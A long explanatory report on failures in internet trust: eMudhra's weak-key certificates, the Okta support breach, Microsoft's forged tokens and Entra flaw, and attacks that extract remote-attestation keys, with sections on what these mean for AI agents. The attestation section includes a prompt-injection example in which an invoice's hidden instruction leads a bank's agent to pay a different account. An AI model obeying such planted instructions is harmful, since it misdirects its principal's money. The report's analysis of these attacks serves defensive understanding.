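An early warning may have come on 29 May 2025, when eMudhra published revocation lists for six new intermediates. The signatures on all six failed because staff had used the wrong keys. Sectigo noticed and emailed eMudhra on 3 June, but a filter quarantined the message. A second email on 5 June got through, and by the next morning eMudhra had re-signed the lists with the correct keys. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025), the public record of the case, attributes the error to a manual process with too few checks. eMudhra automated the process, and the case was soon closed.

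At least one of those six intermediates, EM DV TLS CA - G3B, is among the eight with weak keys. Staff may well have first signed the lists with the strong original keys, which didn't match the certificates, and then resolved the mismatch by switching to the weak copies. This is an inference, and the 2025 record doesn't mention a second set of keys. If it is right, eMudhra came across the fault five weeks after the ceremony but changed the signing keys when it should have replaced the certificates.

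The certificates were also public, because CAs must enter their intermediates in a shared register, the Common CA Database. Mozilla Bugzilla's other *eMudhra* report (2025) records that on 9 May 2025, two days late, eMudhra entered an intermediate created on the day of the ceremony. On 17 October 2026, a researcher known as Wayne ran a check against this register and found the weak keys.

### From the report to the block

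Wayne signed the message "We have a problem here – Wayne" with each of the eight keys and sent the signatures to Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and eMudhra. Anyone could check the signatures against the public keys in the certificates, so he could prove he had the private keys without sharing them.

The Chrome team received his report at 18:05 UTC and published a block at 19:45. Mozilla received its report at 20:06. By 22:59 its block had reached all Firefox users with standard settings, without an update or restart, according to Mozilla's account as relayed by eMudhra (2026). Apple blocked the certificates on 19 October, and Google Play Services delivered an equivalent block to Android devices the same day. Microsoft followed on 20 October, but Edge on Windows 10 was still connecting that day to test sites that used the bad certificates, according to Mediasat's *Eight TLS certificates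 with weak keys threaten internet security* (2026), which relays reporting by Ars Technica.

eMudhra revoked the eight intermediates on 18 October, within 14 hours of confirming the problem. That was prompt, but Chrome and Firefox had already blocked them. In 2011 browser makers had to wait 41 days after DigiNotar's own discovery, because the company told nobody. Wayne told the browser makers and the company together, so the speed of the response didn't depend on eMudhra's honesty.

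Mozilla's Dennis Jackson made the case public on 20 October, after several people had recovered the keys on their own and some had said so publicly. Mozilla also removed the eMudhra root that had signed the intermediates, emSign ECC Root CA - G3, from its root list, which many other programs copy, and Chrome scheduled the same step for 27 October. The removal was meant to protect software that receives no block lists. It also cut off about 30,800 certificates that eMudhra had issued through other intermediates under the same root. None of these certificates had been signed with the weak keys. They all belonged to a single group of institutions in the United States, whose websites needed replacements.

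eMudhra moved these customers to an older root, G1, which uses a different type of key. Its board decided on 22 October to leave the business of website certificates, as The Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* reports. Four days later the company's leadership apologised, writing that "the flaw was ours", and it later appointed KPMG as an outside reviewer.

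The older root didn't last either. In October, an eMudhra engineer said the intermediates with the other type of key were safe. The company then found that their private keys had passed through the ceremony computer's ordinary memory, outside the protection of the hardware modules. It withdrew the assurance and revoked eight more intermediates. On 4 November, Google called eMudhra's answers about its key handling unsatisfactory.

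Google and Mozilla chose to phase out G1, refusing certificates with log receipts dated after 16 November but letting older ones run until they expire. Apple chose to stop trusting all of them on 30 November. Microsoft said it would begin removing all ten remaining eMudhra roots from Windows, Edge and Azure on 16 November. The American customers had just moved and now had to move again, and in early November eMudhra said many were still doing so. eMudhra's document-signing and software businesses continue, whereas DigiNotar went bankrupt.

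### Did anyone use the keys?

Before blocking the six intermediates, Google found no website certificates from them in the logs, according to The New Indian Express' *How a flaw in eMudhra's digital keys raised concerns over internet security* (2026). Jackson's disclosure site, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), concludes that attackers could not have targeted people using Firefox, Chrome, Edge or Safari. That seems right, because an attacker would have needed receipts from more than one log, and the operators of all those logs would then have had to fail to publish the certificate. There is no sign of that. Investigators at DigiNotar had no comparable evidence, since the intruder controlled the only records.

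The logs can't show whether anyone forged certificates to target other software. Many programs accept a certificate without requiring a log receipt, so a forger who targeted them had no reason to log anything. The logs also cover only website certificates, so they can't show whether an attacker used the two code-signing intermediates to sign malware that Windows would attribute to a trusted publisher.

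India's technology ministry nonetheless said that the weak keys had affected Indian sites and apps only slightly and briefly. Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Indian firm's key-making error leaves holes* objects that it was unclear how the ministry could know this, since anyone could have exploited the keys at any time after April 2025 without leaving a public trace. The newspaper's argument is stronger. eMudhra's statement that it knows of no misuse is also weak evidence, because an attacker could recover the keys from a public certificate without accessing the company's computers.

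Cloudflare looked for attacks in its traffic. After it began recording on 21 October, it counted about 22,000 attempts in a week to connect to servers that used the bad intermediates. Two thirds were visits to test sites. Nearly all the rest went to servers whose certificates the weak keys had signed, presumably by people who had made them after the news broke. In about 160 connections, the certificates named other organisations' domains, some of them for household devices. Cloudflare's analysts think these were the servers' default settings rather than attempts at interception. Every connection that checked the certificate failed.

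This is reassuring about the week after the disclosure, but it doesn't cover the 17 months before it. Cloudflare said it had seen no sign of targeted interception but couldn't rule it out. An attacker would also have needed to get between the two ends of a connection, as in Iran in 2011. That makes mass attacks difficult, but whoever runs the wireless network in a café or university can do it to the people using that network.

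### Why other software stayed exposed

Browser makers can change their browsers' lists of trusted certificates overnight. Most other software that connects to the internet has no equivalent. A program may use the operating system's root store, a copy that came with its programming language, a copy inside one of its libraries, or a file that an administrator installed years ago. Many of these programs never check a revocation list, so they keep trusting a revoked intermediate until someone changes their root store or updates the code that checks certificates.

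After Apple blocked the eMudhra certificates on 19 October, Safari refused them, but curl, a command-line tool for fetching web content, still accepted them on the same computer. The copy of curl that comes with macOS checks certificates against its own file and doesn't look up revocation information. It went on accepting them, as did git, the tool programmers use to fetch and share code, until Apple released new versions of macOS without the roots. iTnews' *Cloudflare warns fixing botched eMudhra certs goes beyond browsers* describes Jackson's workaround of deleting two roots from the file by hand, eMudhra's and the Sectigo root that led to the cross-signed copies. Deleting only eMudhra's would have left a valid path, the same problem that cross-signing caused after DigiNotar.

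Containers cause a similar problem. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, often including a root store, which stays as it was when the container was built. An administrator can therefore update the host machine and leave every container on it exposed. Programs written in the language Go can need rebuilding too. The Go project released a version that rejects the eight intermediates, but a program compiled with an older version keeps the old behaviour until its developer recompiles it with the newer one.

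The disclosure site lists fixes for more than 20 packages, including Debian, Ubuntu, Node.js and Python's certifi, a widely used copy of Mozilla's root list. Most arrived within days, but the site still listed FreeBSD's as pending. A fix protects a system only after an administrator installs it, and Cloudflare warned that developers may not know which component checks certificates for their program. It can be the HTTP library, the language, the operating system or a custom setting. A successful test in a browser therefore doesn't show whether a background service on the same machine is protected.

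Even with large engineering teams and advance warning, Cloudflare took more than a day to patch its own servers. It learned of the weak keys at about 17:00 UTC on 19 October, nearly two days after Chrome's team, and finished patching at 19:20 the next day. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains Go's cryptography, expects the clean-up to take a long time because of forgotten Linux machines, household devices and containers. In Mint's *Google, Apple and Mozilla block 8 eMudhra certificates over weak keys* (2026), he suggests that it may be harder than the clean-up after Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read the memory of a large share of the web's servers.

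To see who was still exposed, Cloudflare added two invisible requests to some of the pages it uses to check whether visitors are bots. One went to a server with an eMudhra certificate and the other, for comparison, to a server with an ordinary one. After 50 million of these probes, the analysts concluded that up-to-date browsers were mostly safe, but bots and old browsers were not. Android WebView, which displays web pages inside phone apps, still accepted the bad certificates in 30 to 40 percent of its probes, and in more than half of those from large networks. The analysts warn that the sample is heavily skewed, that they hadn't confirmed which visitors were bots, and that they changed the settings several times during the measurement.

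### What this implies for AI agents

Cloudflare (2026) says that AI agents already make billions of requests a day, browsing the web and calling services directly. Nobody seems to have measured how agents check certificates, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. An agent typically runs on a server, often in a container, and uses software libraries to reach its language model and other online services. If so, most agents run on the kind of software that stayed exposed longest after eMudhra's failure, and an attack on it would leave no trace in the logs. An agent that works through a regularly updated copy of Chrome would be better protected.

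Cloudflare's probes give this some support, since visitors that looked like bots did worse in several groups. But the probes reached only visitors that run JavaScript, which excludes agents that call services without a browser. Those agents may well do even worse, because they depend entirely on libraries and root stores that somebody has to update.

An attacker on the path between such an agent and a service could have used one of the eight keys to impersonate the service, collect the agent's password or session token, and send back any answers they chose.

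The same weakness affects the websites that check agents. They usually fetch operators' key directories with server software, and an attacker needs a false certificate to forge a directory. Cloudflare said that its systems had trusted the eMudhra certificates, so until it patched them, an attacker could easily have obtained that false certificate. Diverting Cloudflare's traffic would have been harder, and there is no report that anyone tried such an attack.

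### Genuine certificates in the wrong hands

eMudhra's weak keys were easy to condemn once somebody had looked at them. Other failures produce certificates that are correct in every technical respect, from an authority whose keys are sound, but that belong to the wrong person.

In April 2026 DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, reported such a case in Mozilla's bug 2033170. An attacker sent a malicious file through the company's customer support chat and used the resulting access to obtain 27 extended validation code-signing certificates, which a CA is supposed to issue only after stricter checks on the applicant. The attacker then used them to sign malware from the Zhong Stealer family. According to *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise* (NewMaxx, 2026), DigiCert's own detection missed the problem, and an outside researcher alerted the company. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates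 in all. Certificate Transparency doesn't cover code signing, so outsiders had no public list to search for certificates that DigiCert shouldn't have issued.

In October 2026, Google reported a different route, in which hijackers took over country-code domains, whose names end in a national code such as .nl, and obtained genuine certificates for them. A CA normally checks only that an applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking for a particular code in its DNS records. A hijacker can supply that code, so a CA that follows every rule will issue the certificate. There is then no faulty key to block and no reason to remove a root. The certificate goes into the public logs, where it looks like a routine renewal to everyone except the domain's rightful owner, who knows she never asked for it.

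## How have identity providers such as Okta and Microsoft been turned against their customers?

Attackers also get genuine credentials through identity providers. In September and October 2023, an intruder copied session tokens from files that customers had sent to Okta and used them to get into five of those customers' Okta accounts. Earlier that year, a group that US investigators link to China forged Microsoft login tokens and read American officials' email. In 2025, a researcher found a flaw that would have let him take control of almost any organisation's accounts on Microsoft's login service.

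### How session tokens ended up in Okta's support files

The intruder broke into Okta's customer support system rather than its login service. When a customer reports a fault, the support staff often ask for an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, a recording of everything a browser and a website send each other. The recording shows where an exchange went wrong, but it can also include the session token the browser sent with each request. Anyone who opens the file while the token is still valid can act as the person who made the recording. That person is often the customer's Okta administrator, who can add users and change the login rules for the whole company.

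In its October 2023 notice to customers, Okta recommended removing tokens from HAR files before sharing them, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2023), a security news site. The advice is sound, but it relies on customers remembering an extra step while dealing with another problem.

The intruder got in with a service account, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (2023), David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, writes that an employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and that the service account's username and password had ended up in the employee's personal Google account. He thinks the intruder most likely broke into that Google account or one of the employee's own devices.

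The service account could view and update support cases. From 28 September to 17 October 2023, the intruder used it to open files belonging to 134 customers, then used tokens from those files to gain working sessions at five of them. Attackers had also targeted support staff in January 2022, when the hacking group LAPSUS$ reached the workstation of a support engineer at Sitel, an Okta contractor. Okta (2022) told customers that its service "has not been breached". The attacker who obtained certificates from DigiCert in 2026 also came in through customer support.

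### Customers noticed before Okta did

1Password, which makes a password manager, noticed first. On 29 September, a member of its IT team received an email about a list of Okta administrators, which they hadn't requested, and alerted the company's security team. According to 1Password's *Security Incident report* (2023), an intruder had reused the session in which the employee had recently made a HAR file for Okta's support staff. Besides requesting the list, the intruder had altered and switched on a link that let 1Password's Google system act as a second identity provider. Okta's support staff told 1Password that this resembled a known campaign, in which attackers set up a second provider so that they can log in as other people in the company.

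1Password reported the activity to Okta the same day. Okta first suspected that 1Password had fallen victim to malware or phishing, and 1Password's investigators came to suspect the employee's laptop. They had good reason to rule out Okta, because its logs showed that its support engineer had not opened the HAR file until after the attack. The investigators tested the logs by downloading the file from the support case themselves, and the download appeared in the logs as expected.

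But the intruder had used the support system's Files tab instead of going through the case. The system recorded downloads from that tab as a different type of event, under a different number. Okta's staff searched only the events linked to cases, which is how 1Password's test had been recorded, so for 14 days they missed the intruder's downloads in their own logs.

A second, stronger warning came from BeyondTrust, a security company that had also sent Okta a HAR file at a support agent's request. BeyondTrust (2023) reports that within 30 minutes of the upload on 2 October, someone used the token from the file through an IP address in Malaysia linked to anonymising services. BeyondTrust told Okta of its concerns that day. On 3 October, after ruling out its own systems as the source, it asked Okta's support staff to pass the matter to their security team, and it repeated its concerns in calls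 on 11 and 13 October. Okta's deputy security chief, Charlotte Wylie, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company initially believed the problem lay elsewhere.

On 13 October, BeyondTrust gave Okta an IP address that the attacker had used. Okta's staff searched for it and by 16 October had found the service account and the downloads they had overlooked. They disabled the account the next day and revoked the tokens in the files they knew about.

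Okta did not yet know about all the stolen files. On 18 October it discovered that its copy of the logs lacked the intruder's final hours. Later that day, the intruder used a token to enter Cloudflare's Okta account. On 19 October Okta found more stolen files and revoked the tokens in those as well. The token used against Cloudflare probably came from one of these files, though Okta has not confirmed this. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) takes the attack as a sign that the intruder could still reach Okta's support system on 18 October. By Okta's account the intruder had already lost that access, which would mean that a token copied earlier was still valid.

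Cloudflare detected the attack more than 24 hours before Okta notified it. On 19 October, Okta told its customers whether the incident had affected them. BeyondTrust had waited 17 days for confirmation. 1Password received confirmation on 20 October, three weeks after its first report.

### What the customers' own settings stopped

Strong logins did not protect these customers because the intruder used copied session tokens, which browsers receive after login. BeyondTrust's administrator used FIDO2, in which a device proves its identity by signing a fresh challenge, leaving no code for a fraudster to collect. The copied token let the intruder skip that challenge.

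Other settings did help. BeyondTrust allowed access to Okta's administration pages only from computers that the company managed and that ran Okta's own verification app, so Okta turned the intruder away. Okta also required another proof of identity before showing the employee's main dashboard. The intruder then switched to Okta's API, the interface through which programs give it instructions, which the rule about managed computers did not cover. There the intruder created an account called svc_network_backup, a name that would blend in with BeyondTrust's real service accounts. BeyondTrust's security team, which had received alerts, disabled the account before anyone could use it. BeyondTrust's report credits one of its own products for some of those alerts, so it also serves as advertising, but its dates match Okta's timeline.

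1Password was partly lucky, because the intruder's request for a list had triggered the email that alerted the company. Over the following weekend, it removed the altered Google link, blocked logins through other providers, shortened administrators' sessions and cut the number of top-level administrators. The intruder returned early on Monday 2 October and tried to log in through the Google link, but it was gone. *Okta Support System incident and 1Password* (Canahuati, 2023) reports that the intruder reached no user data.

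At Cloudflare, the intruder took over two employees' Okta accounts, which Cloudflare noticed before Okta warned it. Zaman and colleagues credit early detection and the separate protection of the company's production network for keeping customers' data safe. But according to Cloudflare's *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, the company failed to replace one access token and the credentials of three service accounts stolen in the Okta breach, and an attacker returned using them. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker began exploring on 14 November and reached the company's internal wiki and bug database before staff noticed on 23 November. Cloudflare removed the attacker the next day, and network barriers again limited the damage.

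### From 134 customers to nearly all of them

Okta first described the affected customers as a very small part of its more than 18,000, and the final count of 134 was less than 1 percent. In November its investigators recreated the reports that the intruder had run in the support system, and one file was much smaller than the size recorded in the logs. They had left a filter on. Without the filter, the file was close to the logged size and listed every user of the support system.

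The intruder had run that report on 28 September, the first day of the break-in. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) disclosed it to customers two months later, on 29 November. Some US government customers and users of Okta's Auth0 product had separate support systems, which the intruder didn't enter. For 99.6 percent of the people listed, the only contact details were a name and an email address.

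This is much less serious than a stolen session, but many of the people on the list are Okta administrators, who log in to the support system with the same account they use at work. Knowing who they are would help an attacker trick them. Okta reported that 94 percent of its customers already required administrators to use more than a password, which left the other 6 percent easier targets.

Okta also offered customers a setting that makes administrators log in again if their session moves to a different network, and it introduced default limits on administrator sessions of 12 hours in total and 15 minutes without activity. The network check would probably have stopped the intruder at BeyondTrust, but the time limits might not have, since the intruder acted within 30 minutes of the upload and could have kept the session active.

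### One Microsoft key from 2016

Okta's intruder needed a separate token for every person they impersonated. The group Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had something more powerful, a signing key that Microsoft's login system used to certify users' identities. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US panel of government officials and private-sector experts that investigated major security incidents, and Microsoft cooperated with it.

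Microsoft's email service opens a mailbox to anyone who presents a token signed by the login system for the mailbox's owner. Anyone who holds the signing key can therefore create a token for any user and open that user's mailbox without logging in.

Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail addresses, and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, but Microsoft stopped doing this in 2021 after it led to a large outage. Microsoft also had no alarm for keys that were too old, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

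A consumer key should not have given access to the mailboxes of governments and companies, which use a separate login system with its own keys. But Microsoft had published both systems' keys in one place, at customers' request, and had not properly updated its token-checking software to distinguish them. As a result, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, accepted tokens signed with either system's keys. According to the Board, the consumer key and this flaw together gave Storm-0558 access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

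The group used this access on few targets, which Microsoft believes was to avoid detection. From mid-May 2023, or possibly earlier, it read mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US State and Commerce departments, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the American ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, where some of its targets were preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing. The key could also have opened other Microsoft applications. Microsoft bases its confidence that this didn't happen on its own logs and its tracking of the group.

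### Who noticed the forged tokens

The State Department noticed suspicious activity in its email on 15 June 2023. The next day, an alert that its staff had written to detect unusual mailbox access, which they called Big Yellow Taxi, went off several times. The alert depended on a log called MailItemsAccessed, which Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence. The alert had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

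Few of the other victims, if any, had bought the premium log. Having it would not have been enough, because it records so much that few organisations study it in detail. Microsoft told the Commerce Department about the break-in on 23 June and switched on the log for it, but the log recorded only later activity, and Microsoft had not collected the same data for earlier weeks. Microsoft first dated the group's access to 21 June, but later revised this to 6 June based on other records.

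Microsoft's engineers at first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or broken into devices, and on their advice Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days gathering victims' devices. On 26 June, Microsoft discovered that the tokens were forgeries that its login system had never issued. The Board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, two days before that discovery, and doesn't explain this order.

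After the key stopped working, Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with it, so every further attempt to use it had to come from the attackers. This helped Microsoft determine what it believes is the exact number of people targeted.

Notifying those people was also difficult, because some took Microsoft's warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon received an email advising him to change his password, thought it looked fraudulent, and changed the password without using the link. But changing a password doesn't protect against a forged token, which works without the password.

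### What Microsoft could not explain

Nobody has publicly established how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 it said the most probable explanation was that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and the saved copy of its memory had mistakenly included the key. In this account, the copy then ended up on the ordinary corporate network, where the group could reach it through an engineer's account it had taken over.

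The group did break into the engineer's account. The engineer had joined Microsoft through its 2020 purchase of Affirmed Networks, and apparently brought a laptop that the group had already compromised. But soon after publishing its explanation, Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash record containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct the public statement until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions.

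Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers were judging their own risk on the belief that Microsoft had found the cause. The Board's argument is stronger, because a company that doesn't know how it lost one key can't rule out that it lost others. The Board listed that possibility as unresolved. The Board also concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

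### A flaw that required no stolen key

Entra ID is Microsoft's identity provider for organisations. Each customer has its own separate area, called a tenant, and administrators called Global Admins control everything in it. In July 2025 the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that a token from his own test tenant let him act as any user in any other tenant, including its Global Admins. He thinks this probably worked on every tenant except those in Microsoft's separate national clouds, which have their own signing keys (Mollema 2025, *One Token to rule them all*). He tried it only on tenants he had permission to use.

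The token was a genuine one, of an undocumented type that Microsoft's services use when one service acts on a user's behalf in another. An old interface for managing Entra did not properly check which tenant the token came from. Customers could not have protected themselves, because their login rules, such as requiring a managed computer, did not apply to these tokens.

An attacker could have read an organisation's staff records, security settings and the recovery keys for its encrypted computers. By acting as a Global Admin, the attacker could also have created accounts, given them any permissions, and accessed the organisation's email, files and cloud servers.

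Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. On 6 August, Microsoft stopped customers' applications from obtaining such tokens for the old interface. It published a short notice on 4 September under the number CVE-2025-55241. The Stack (2025) gives the official severity score as 9, while ITPro's *A terrifying Microsoft flaw could’ve allowed hackers to compromise every Entra ID* gives it as 10, the maximum.

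Microsoft searched its internal records and found no sign that anyone had abused the flaw. That is the only evidence on the question, and customers cannot check it because reading data through the old interface left no trace in the victim's logs. Changes usually left an entry, but under a real administrator's name. Mollema noticed that these entries paired the administrator's address with the name of a Microsoft program, such as Exchange, and he published a search that customers can run to find them.

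Microsoft's notice told customers that the flaw "requires no customer action to resolve". SecurityWeek objects that this wording hid how serious the threat had been. The statement was accurate about the fix, which Microsoft made on its own servers, but less helpful about any earlier compromise, since an account that an attacker had created before 17 July would presumably have kept working.

### Stolen sessions and forged tokens

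Someone who copies a session token takes over a real login and gets one person's access until the session ends. Someone who has the signing key can forge tokens for any user the key covers, without a login or a mistake by the victim. Ryan Galluzzo of the US standards institute NIST told *Fierce Network* that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with (*Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*). *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft for government agencies and cloud companies, treats forgery and theft as separate threats.

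The Entra flaw required neither, but it would have given an attacker at least as much reach as Storm-0558's 2016 key. Both cases arose because a Microsoft service checked that a signature was genuine but not whether it was valid for that customer. If Microsoft had made the second check, Storm-0558's key would have opened only consumer mailboxes.

Customers' logs were most useful in the Okta breach. BeyondTrust could see its administrator's account in use through a Malaysian IP address with no login from there, a strong sign of a copied session. But 1Password found that some of the intruder's actions, such as viewing groups, left no log entries. Storm-0558's victims could see the intrusion only if they had paid for the right log and knew what normal access looked like. Use of the Entra flaw would have left no trace in customers' logs unless the attacker changed something.

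Okta's customers could end the stolen sessions, disable new accounts and tighten their settings without waiting for Okta, and 1Password did so three weeks before it knew the cause. Microsoft's customers could do none of this, but Microsoft could shut out the attacker everywhere at once by retiring a key or fixing a faulty check.

*Okta Discloses Support System Breach* (2023), from the security training organization SANS Institute, includes an editor's comment that companies should not outsource identity management without their own plan for detecting its compromise. This advice applies to the Okta breach and, for customers who had the relevant log, to Storm-0558. No plan would have detected someone quietly reading data through the Entra flaw.

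Companies that give AI agents accounts with an identity provider would face the same risks, and might find stolen sessions harder to notice. This is an inference, as none of these cases involved agents. BeyondTrust became suspicious because a person seemed to be in the wrong country, but an agent on rented cloud machines may routinely change IP address. 1Password relied on an employee who knew what they had and hadn't requested. An agent's operator would need a separate record of the agent's instructions to check its requests in the same way.

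## What if the service that vouches for an agent's hardware or model is broken?

A copied session token works because the receiving service can't tell which machine sent it. Remote attestation, which provides hardware-backed evidence of what a machine is running, could identify the sending machine. Some researchers also want to use it to prove which AI model an agent runs. The evidence depends on secret keys inside processors, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers extracted such keys, or forged the evidence, on recent Intel and AMD servers.

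### How remote attestation works

Suppose a bank lets AI agents into its customers' accounts, but only agents whose software it has approved. An operator applies with an agent that runs on a rented server. The bank can't inspect the server, and the operator and the server's owner could both lie about it. With attestation, the bank relies on the processor instead:

1. The processor loads the agent's software into a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). It encrypts the area's memory and should keep everyone else out, including the machine's owner.
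2. The processor calculates a hash of the software, a short code that comes out differently if anyone has changed even one letter. Engineers call this code the measurement.
3. The processor puts the measurement into a report, along with the version of its own firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip). It signs the report with a key that traces back to the chip maker.
4. The bank, or a verification service working for it, follows a chain of certificates from that key to the maker's root key, much as a browser does with a website's certificate.
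5. The bank or service compares the measurement with a list of approved values and checks that the firmware is recent enough. If everything matches, the bank admits the agent.

Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that, with a TEE, one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data. The bank therefore has to trust the chip maker but not the cloud company. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a real one with others. Nvidia offers similar protection for graphics processors, which run most large AI models.

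The attestation report covers the software as it was at startup. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) mentions an attack in which a machine's owner adds code to a protected virtual machine through start-up tables that the measurement leaves out. The measurement would be correct, but the bank would still be wrong about what was running.

### What proposals for agents want it to prove

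*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes a way to show the software behind a request, which a Web Bot Auth signature does not reveal. Each organisation would run its own certificate authority, which would list an agent's approved model, tools and system prompt (the standing instructions the operator gives the model) in the agent's credential. Every request would carry a signed report of what the agent is running, and the company receiving the request would compare the report with the credential.

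Nguyen and Husain tested the idea by simulating 14 kinds of attack on agents built on five models. Without the check, an attacker who quietly swapped an agent's model succeeded every time, because the agent's key and certificate stayed the same. The check stopped all of these attacks. For attacks that changed the system prompt, it raised the share stopped from 27 to 100 percent.

These results show that comparing a true measurement with an approved value works. They don't test attestation itself, because in the simulation the same program takes and checks the measurements, without signatures or protected hardware. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge this, and reasonably say that a signature would have added nothing because nobody could tamper with the simulated measurements. But on a real network, the operator who might want to cheat also controls the machine that produces the report.

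The proposal is also harder to apply when the model runs on another company's servers. Many agents are small programs that send each question over the internet to an AI company. Attesting the operator's machine would then cover the program but not the model, so the AI company would have to supply its own report.

Attestation could also show that nobody has copied a credential to another machine. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that anyone with a model's files can run many copies at once, and that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying each copy to hardware. Creating an agent's signing key inside the protected area, and never letting the key leave, ties the agent to its hardware. A thief who copied everything else on the server still couldn't sign as the agent.

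### What it can't prove

Even perfect attestation would not show that an agent is doing what its principal (the person or company it acts for) wants. Otsuka and colleagues list checking intent as one of five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a credential that proves what an agent is "cannot guarantee what it will *do*".

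Suppose the bank's approved agent reads an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a different account. If the agent obeys, its measurement stays the same because its model, tools and system prompt haven't changed. Nguyen and Husain treat such hidden instructions as a separate problem that their attestation checks don't address. An operator can also give an approved agent a dishonest task. Attestation helps narrow down what kind of program is asking, but the bank still has to judge the request.

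### Three places where it can fail

Attestation depends on the key in the chip, the maker's service that certifies the key, and the list of approved measurements.

If someone extracts a chip's key, they can sign any report in that chip's name. They no longer need the chip, because software on any computer can produce the signature.

A break-in at the maker's certification service would be much worse. AMD distributes the certificates for its chips' keys through its Key Distribution Service, and they all lead to one AMD root key. Anyone who controlled that root key could certify keys that no chip had ever held, and so fake any number of genuine-looking machines. That would be the hardware equivalent of Storm-0558's theft of a Microsoft signing key. This is an inference from the design, since the attacks described below all targeted machines rather than a maker's service.

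The certification service can also mislead verifiers without a break-in. Its certificates show that a key belongs to a genuine chip with a certain firmware version, but the chip maker cannot tell if somebody has since copied the key.

If the list of approved measurements contains a wrong entry, no one has to forge anything. In Nguyen and Husain's design, the agent's own organisation supplies the approved values, so the bank would learn that the agent matches what its operator approved, but not whether anyone else has examined the model. An intruder who got into the operator's certificate authority could approve a different model, and the agent would then pass the check with a truthful report.

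### From Foreshadow to BadRAM

Researchers were extracting attestation keys long before anyone proposed attesting AI agents. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack extracted them from Intel's SGX using only software. *SGAxe* later recovered a key that protects an SGX program's stored data, then attacked remote attestation. *SGX.fail*, a survey of such attacks, reports that researchers have demonstrated hardware attacks against nearly every TEE in use.

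In 2024 a similar attack, BadRAM, targeted AMD's SEV-SNP. The researchers needed physical access to the memory modules and less than $10 of equipment to fake attestation reports, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of them work, says Intel and AMD then released software fixes.

### Three attacks with a circuit board

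In 2025 researchers published three attacks that software fixes don't stop. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. The attacks exploit a shortcut in server chips' memory encryption, which always turns identical data at the same address into identical scrambled text and so reveals patterns. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that Intel's older SGX for ordinary PCs avoided this by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Intel's server chips could protect up to a terabyte of memory, compared with 512 megabytes for the older SGX.

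Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, worked on both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV, using an interposer that cost less than 50 euros. On Intel machines, it let the researchers read and change protected memory, which can include attestation keys. KU Leuven says an attacker with access to the motherboard, for instance through data-centre maintenance staff, can do this without leaving a trace.

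Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which targets only SGX. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attacker needs physical access to the server and an interposer that costs less than $1,000 to build from second-hand electronics. The researchers extracted a working attestation key. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them saying this lets any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code unprotected.

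Both attacks worked on older servers with DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended WireTap to the DDR5 memory in newer servers, again for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which the server's owner already has. The researchers extracted the key that certifies all SGX and TDX reports from an Intel server in the "UpToDate" state, the status for a fully trusted machine. They could then sign any report they chose.

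They also used the forged Intel reports to get past Nvidia's protection. They presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and ran programs, including a chat interface for a language model, with no protection.

Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest servers, but not AMD's attestation key. This is less serious for AMD than losing the attestation key would be, but it would matter for an agent whose signing key is protected in this way, because a thief could copy the key.

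### "Out of scope"

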